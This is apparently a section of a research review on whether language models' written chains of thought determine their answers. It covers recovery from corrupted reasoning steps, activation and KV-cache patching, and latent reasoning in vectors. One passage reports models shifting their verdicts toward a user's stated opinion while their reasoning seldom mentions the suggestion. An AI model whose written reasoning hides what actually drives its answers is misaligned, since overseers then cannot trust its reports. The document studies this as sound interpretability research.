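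The models nearly always recovered, although the smallest recovered least often and early changes did more harm than late ones. The researchers used only problems that every model had solved, so the problems were relatively easy for the larger models.

Recovery often made the reasoning longer. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more than in their original chains. After the Wikipedia text, the increase ranged from 53% to 665%. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after a wrong step. It did the same after a correct step from another model, so the extra length was not a response to the error.

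The models often responded to an interruption with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right". Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the reasoning, however, removed many expressions of doubt, and the model then continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including inserting errors.

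This suggests that doubt helps models recover, but paraphrasing also changes other aspects of style. In a more direct test on logic problems, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each change to the reasoning. Adding it raised the models' recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the change was the start of an unrelated chain of thought, inserted early on. After a wrong step or a false fact, it raised the rate by only about one point.

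Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found larger losses, which depended on the type of error. They asked 13 models to finish partly completed solutions to school maths problems. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with undamaged solutions.

| Change to the solution | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 18.0 | 58 | 7 |
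| Changed units | 8.6 | 33 | 8 |
| False claim attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

In one example, the solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini used 54 in the next step and got the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash, given a similar error in another problem, labeled it a typo and recalculated. The losses from changed units are harder to interpret because many questions do not specify the answer's unit. Each test used only 100 problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

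### Why the two tests differ

Both studies found that larger models recover better, and the biggest losses in *Fragile Thoughts* were in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. But size is not the only factor, because models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recovered well in von Recum and colleagues' study.

The studies differed in whose reasoning the models continued and in how that reasoning was damaged. In the first, each model continued its own long chain, where it had already worked on the problem and often checked itself. In the second, it continued a short solution from the dataset, typically given as part of a task to complete. A model may reasonably treat such a solution as correct. A wrong step added to an intact chain leaves the earlier correct steps available, while changing the result of a calculation replaces the number that the next step needs.

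Training probably matters too. Von Recum and colleagues tested how well models could find the first mistake in someone else's reasoning. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 50.8% on word sorting, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary version, but the two were almost equal on arithmetic, at 76.4% and 76.0%. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that four ordinary models rarely corrected their own errors, but inserting expressions of uncertainty steered them away from wrong paths. These models may be able to recover but seldom start checking on their own.

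A model can still reach the correct answer after a reasoning step is damaged, either by silently ignoring the damaged step or by correcting it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates these cases and reports corrections in 27% of continuations. The paper argues that if the model still reaches the right answer, the written reasoning did not determine it. That is plausible when the model ignores the damaged step, but when it writes a correction, the answer may depend on the corrected text. To test this, a researcher would have to remove the correction as well, and the model might then write it again.

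## Patching internal states across a long chain of reasoning

Editing or transplanting reasoning text changes both the words and every internal state the model computes from them. To find out which of these states matter, researchers can patch activations in runs hundreds of tokens long.

### What changes when the run is long

Ordinary patching uses two prompts with the same number of tokens, so each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Two sampled chains of thought don't line up like this. The 200th token may be a digit in one chain and a comma in the other. If one run contains no written reasoning, the other run's reasoning tokens have no counterpart.

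It is also less obvious what to measure in a long chain of reasoning. A patch at one token changes the model's prediction of the next token, and usually also the keys and values that later layers compute at that position. These stay in the cache, and the model can use them at every later token. A patch can therefore leave the next word unchanged and still alter a calculation three sentences later. To see that effect, the researcher has to let the model continue, and the result then depends on sampling.

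Teacher forcing avoids the sampling by feeding the model a fixed text, regardless of what it would have written, and recording its predictions at each token. Every token then has an exact counterpart in any other run on the same text. But this also blocks any effect that works by changing the text. Suppose a patch raises the probability of the word "subtract" from 10% to 90%, but the fixed text contains "add" at that point. The model still reads "add" and predicts the result of an addition, so the patch may seem to have no effect on the answer.

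The number of patches grows with the length of the chain. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) reports that separately patching each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, took 29.58 seconds at one token position. At that rate, a chain of 500 tokens would take about four hours, and one of 10,000 tokens more than three days. Those times cover only each patch's effect on the next token. Running 100 rollouts after each patch would require 16.8 million generations for the 500-token chain.

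### From a reasoning run into a direct answer

Dura and colleagues avoid matching positions by patching many tokens into one. They gave the model 32 arithmetic word problems under two conditions. In one, the prompt contained a worked example with reasoning, and in the other an example with only the answer. Both examples used the phrase "The answer is", so the researchers could find the point in each run where the model was about to give its answer. The procedure, which they call sequential activation patching, was as follows:

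1. Save the output of every head at every token of the written reasoning.
2. Copy one of these outputs into the same head in the run without reasoning, at the position just after "The answer is".
3. Repeat for every token and head, and average the effects over tokens of the same part of speech, such as nouns or numbers.
4. Select the three best heads for each part of speech, and patch all the selected heads together.

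The last step was necessary because single heads had no meaningful effect. The researchers measured the result in two ways. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q, through their average M:

JSD = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M)

It is 0 when P and Q are the same and at most 0.693. The other measure is the fraction of the correct answer's lost lead over the next-best token that the patch restores. The researchers selected heads separately for each measure.

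| Activations patched in | Divergence from the reasoning run | Share of the lead restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 0% |
| Reasoning on the same problem | 0.242 | 17.8% |
| Reasoning on another problem | 0.259 | 9.6% |
| Random numbers | 0.402 | −0.3% |

The random control shows that overwriting these heads with arbitrary values does not help. It is a fairly weak test, because random values are unlike anything the later layers normally receive. The selection also favored real activations, since each head had a real candidate for every part of speech but only one random vector.

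Reasoning on another problem is a more useful comparison. It reduced the divergence 88% as much as reasoning on the same problem did, although it generally cannot supply the right number. Most of the shift in the probabilities therefore seems to come from something the problems share, perhaps a way of solving them or a general tendency to write a number with more confidence. The restored lead depends more on the content of the problem, but it ranged from 93% on one problem to −31% on another.

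Dura and colleagues tested whether the model depends on the selected heads by setting those heads' outputs to zero while it reasoned. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0% for heads selected by divergence with same-problem activations, to 12.5% for heads selected the same way with random activations, and to 37.5% for heads picked at random. The difference between 0% and 12.5% is only four problems. Ranking heads by their response to random activations probably finds the ones most sensitive to any disturbance, and ranking them with same-problem activations may partly do the same.

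The heads are not specific to reasoning either. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on bare sums such as "14 + 312 =" from 34.4% to 9.4%, while zeroing random heads left it unchanged. The experiment gives some evidence that activations from the reasoning help produce the answer, but it does not identify a circuit for reasoning.

### Comparing reasoning tokens with other tokens

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patch in the opposite direction. They start from the run with reasoning, replace one layer's states at all the reasoning tokens with states from a run without reasoning, and measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. Because any replacement might disrupt the model, they also patch the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning.

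Let D_r be the drop from patching the reasoning tokens and D_c the average drop from the control patches, with any increase counted as zero. Their CoT Mediation Index for a layer is

CMI = max(0, D_r − D_c) / (D_r + D_c)

If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control patches lower it by 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The index is set to zero if both drops are very small, and its denominator has a lower limit.

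On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average across layers ranged from 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct to 0.000 for Qwen3-4B. Larger models did not score higher. For example, phi-4 scored 0.0065, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning, with about a quarter as many parameters, scored 0.082. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's training in reasoning. But Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small model without that training, scored 0.045, so the training is probably not the whole explanation.

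They define "bypass" as one minus the index, which suggests that a model with a low score gets its answer without using the text. There are other ways to get a low score:

- The control tokens include the question. If the model needs both the question and the reasoning, and damaging either lowers the log-probability by 1, the index is zero even though the reasoning matters a great deal.
- By a given layer, attention may already have moved the relevant information from the reasoning tokens to later positions. Patching the reasoning tokens then has no effect, although the model used them. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point this out themselves.
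- Averaging over layers lowers the score of a model in which the effect appears in only a few of them.

High scores can also be misleading. The index is a ratio, so drops of 0.06 and 0.02 can give the same score as drops of 0.6 and 0.2. Because the index can't be negative, random variation can only push its average above zero. The researchers call a layer active if its average is above zero, so one prompt with a positive score is enough.

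The control patches may also explain some of the pattern across layers. In phi-2, only the last three of 32 layers were active, which the researchers interpret as a narrow "reasoning window". But replacing the reasoning tokens' states in an early layer changes what all later layers compute at those positions, so if the states in layer 30 matter, a patch in layer 5 should normally do damage too. The early scores may be zero because the control patches did just as much damage there.

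### One response under two prompts

Teacher forcing suits comparisons between two prompts. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, asked models to judge whether a personal story's author was in the wrong. One version of the prompt added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In samples of 500 responses, a keyword search and manual check found that Gemma's reasoning mentioned the suggestion in four and DeepSeek's in 113.

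The researchers fed each model the same response after both versions of the prompt and compared its next-token predictions throughout. The prompts differ in length, but the response does not, so they could match each activation by its position in the response. Recovery is the share of the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions that a patch removes:

recovery = 1 − KL(after patch) / KL(before patch)

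To decide where to patch, they trained a small network to edit the residual stream in a middle layer so that the predictions under one prompt matched those under the other. They then estimated which edits contributed most. Many of these were at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, or in the question "Is the author in the wrong?", which comes after the suggestion in the prompt, while few were at words such as "analyze" that seem important to the reasoning.

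Patching the original activations gave smaller effects, but in the same places. Patching spaces and line breaks in the response recovered 11.4% of the difference in Gemma, and patching the question recovered 11.3% in DeepSeek. Patching both sets of tokens recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Across the comparisons, these effects were 2.3 to 8.1 times as large as those from patching the same number of random tokens.

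The model therefore stores some information about the suggestion at tokens that have little meaning of their own, where a reader of the response would not notice it. But more than 80% of the difference remains after the patch. The measure also gives every token equal weight, so the figures mostly reflect changes in wording and are not shares of the changed verdicts. In one example, the patch made "determine" more likely than "choose", and "guilt" more likely than "suspicious".

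The experiment also leaves out any effect the suggestion has through changing the words of the reasoning, because the words are the same in both runs. With the text as the mediator, the whole difference that Im and colleagues measure is a direct effect, and their patches locate part of it inside the network. To measure how much the same activations contribute to the verdict, they would have to let the model write freely after the patch and compare many rollouts.

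### Moving a place in a list

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, do let the model continue. They hid up to 20 short records, each giving a city and a score, in a long passage and asked models to count them. Without reasoning, the median accuracy of 12 models on 1,000-token passages was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with 20. With reasoning, models usually list the records one by one, which improved accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points on average.

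A list lets a researcher match positions, because the fourth item can correspond to the third even if the wording differs. Shan and colleagues used unnumbered lists from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They copied the residual stream at one layer from the tokens of one item onto those of the previous item. If the third item's states are replaced with the fourth's, the model should then skip the fourth item and list the fifth.

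The items differed in length, so the researchers lined up their ends and patched the longest stretch that fit in both. They also deleted some irrelevant text from the passage so that the copied states came from the same absolute positions as the ones they replaced. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the target item's own states.

Qwen skipped to the predicted record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with none and two in the control, respectively. In nearly all of these successful trials, the model then continued with the next record in order without another patch. Moving the states in the other direction made Qwen repeat a record in 29 of 30 trials and Gemma in 22 of 30. A single patch can therefore change the reasoning for many tokens.

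It is less certain that the patch moves a count. The copied states also contain the city's name, so the model may look for the record after that city in the passage, without tracking a number. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the patch transfers both kinds of information.

Interventions that continue throughout generation are harder to interpret. Certain attention heads attend to the next record just before the model lists it. Zeroing these heads from the last item onwards made the final count wrong in all ten test cases for each model. But zeroing the same number of other heads in the same layers also raised the failure rate, by 37 percentage points in Qwen and 57 in Gemma. Removing heads at every token can therefore cause errors even when those heads are unrelated to the search.

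### Where the final count comes from

Shan and colleagues also tested what the model uses when it gives the total. They kept the finished reasoning fixed and set the states to zero in every layer, either at the records in the passage or at the tokens of the reasoning. They ran a similar test on a small four-layer transformer trained from scratch to list and count chosen letters in scrambled Shakespeare. The table shows how often the final count was correct.

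| Model | No change | Targets in the prompt removed | Reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 97% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 70% | 70% | 15% |
| Small transformer | 95% | 95% | 59% |

Once the list exists, these models therefore count from it and no longer depend on the records in the prompt. The prompt matters while the list is being written. In the small transformer, removing the target letters from the prompt reduced its accuracy at predicting the next list item from 96% to 21%. The prompt affects the answer mainly through the reasoning, as in the simplest mediation graph.

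The large models' reasoning often numbers the records, so they may only have to copy the last number. The small transformer's lists contain no numbers, which makes its result more informative, although its accuracy fell much less than theirs. It may have inferred the list's length from the position of the answer, since each item adds two tokens and removing the states does not change the positions of later tokens.

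Setting states to zero is also an unnatural intervention. The prompt condition makes general damage a less likely explanation, because zeroing the states of other tokens doesn't reduce accuracy. But the reasoning usually contains more tokens than the records and is closer to the answer.

### Patching the cache

The experiment with the list worked because the patch also changed the keys and values that higher layers stored in the cache. In Gemma, the upper layers reuse keys and values from lower ones, so Shan and colleagues patched no higher than layer 22 of 42. A patch near the top could change the next token, but it would leave no altered keys or values for the tokens after it.

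KV-cache patching replaces the stored keys and values directly. The words and the model's earlier predictions stay the same, but the model attends to the new entries when it processes every later token. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the cache at a user's question, which made the model treat an inserted opening about haggis as its own.

Matching positions is still a problem. Many models, including Qwen and Llama, encode a token's position by rotating its key. A key copied from position 40 to position 60 still carries the rotation for position 40, so the researcher has to correct the rotation or use prompts of equal length.

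The cache also allows a finer division of the effects than a text transplant. Let x be a prompt with a hint, x′ the same prompt without it, and r a fixed chain of thought. Write C(x, r) for the keys and values the model computes at the tokens of r when they follow x. The effect of the hint through these internal states alone is

Y(x′, r, C(x, r)) − Y(x′, r, C(x′, r))

where Y is the probability of the hinted answer. The prompt and the words are the same in both terms, and only the cached states differ. In a text transplant, this effect is part of the direct effect, together with any attention the answer pays to the hint itself. Im and colleagues' patches at spaces and line breaks test a small part of this route.

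### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without words. In Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, the model does not sample a token at each step. It takes the final vector at the last position and uses it as the next input. If z₁ to zₖ are the vectors so far and x is the prompt, then

zₖ₊₁ = F(x, z₁, …, zₖ)

After a number of these steps, the model returns to writing text. Researchers call the sequence of vectors a latent chain of thought.

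A chain of reasoning vectors is in some ways easier to patch than text. The model does no sampling between the vectors, so a researcher can repeat the run exactly and compute all four outcomes for a pair of prompts. If both runs use the same number of steps, the third vector, z₃, in one corresponds to the third in the other. As with sentences, replacing z₃ and recomputing the later vectors gives its total effect, while replacing it and keeping the later vectors fixed gives only its direct effect.

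Other checks become harder because a researcher cannot read the later vectors to see whether a deleted idea has returned, and has no probability to measure how natural an inserted vector is. A patch from another problem may put the model in a state it would never otherwise reach, and the researcher would need a separate test to detect this.

### Whether the reasoning is in the text or in the states

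Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that much of a model's reasoning may take place in its latent representations, and that the chain of thought is often an imperfect summary of it. The counting results seem to contradict this, because Qwen3-8B almost never gives the right total without the states at the reasoning tokens.

Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A model can often answer a yes-or-no question about general knowledge in one forward pass, in which case it has little need for the written reasoning. Counting ten records scattered through a long passage is much harder in one pass. Lanham and colleagues had already found that dependence on written reasoning varies widely between tasks. The low index scores are also weak evidence of bypass, for the reasons above.

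The word "latent" can also mean two things. It may mean that the answer comes straight from the prompt without using the reasoning tokens, which the counting experiment rules out for its own task. Or it may mean that the model uses the reasoning tokens as working space and stores results there that the words do not express. The experiment does not rule this out, because setting the states to zero removes both the words and any hidden results.

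Some evidence bears on the second possibility. Spaces and line breaks carry part of a suggestion's influence, so states can hold information the words leave out. In the older model that Lanham and colleagues tested, however, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra working space was not enough. The text determines the cache, so the model can recompute whatever it stores at its reasoning tokens from the same prompt and words.

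Two further interventions on the counting task would help separate the effect of the written list from that of the model's internal states. In the first, the researcher would delete an item from the finished list and let the model recompute everything after it. In the second, the researcher would leave the list unchanged but replace the cached states at its last item with those from a list one item shorter. If only the deletion lowered the total, the model would be counting the items in the text. If the swapped states also lowered it, the model would be relying on a running count kept in its internal states.
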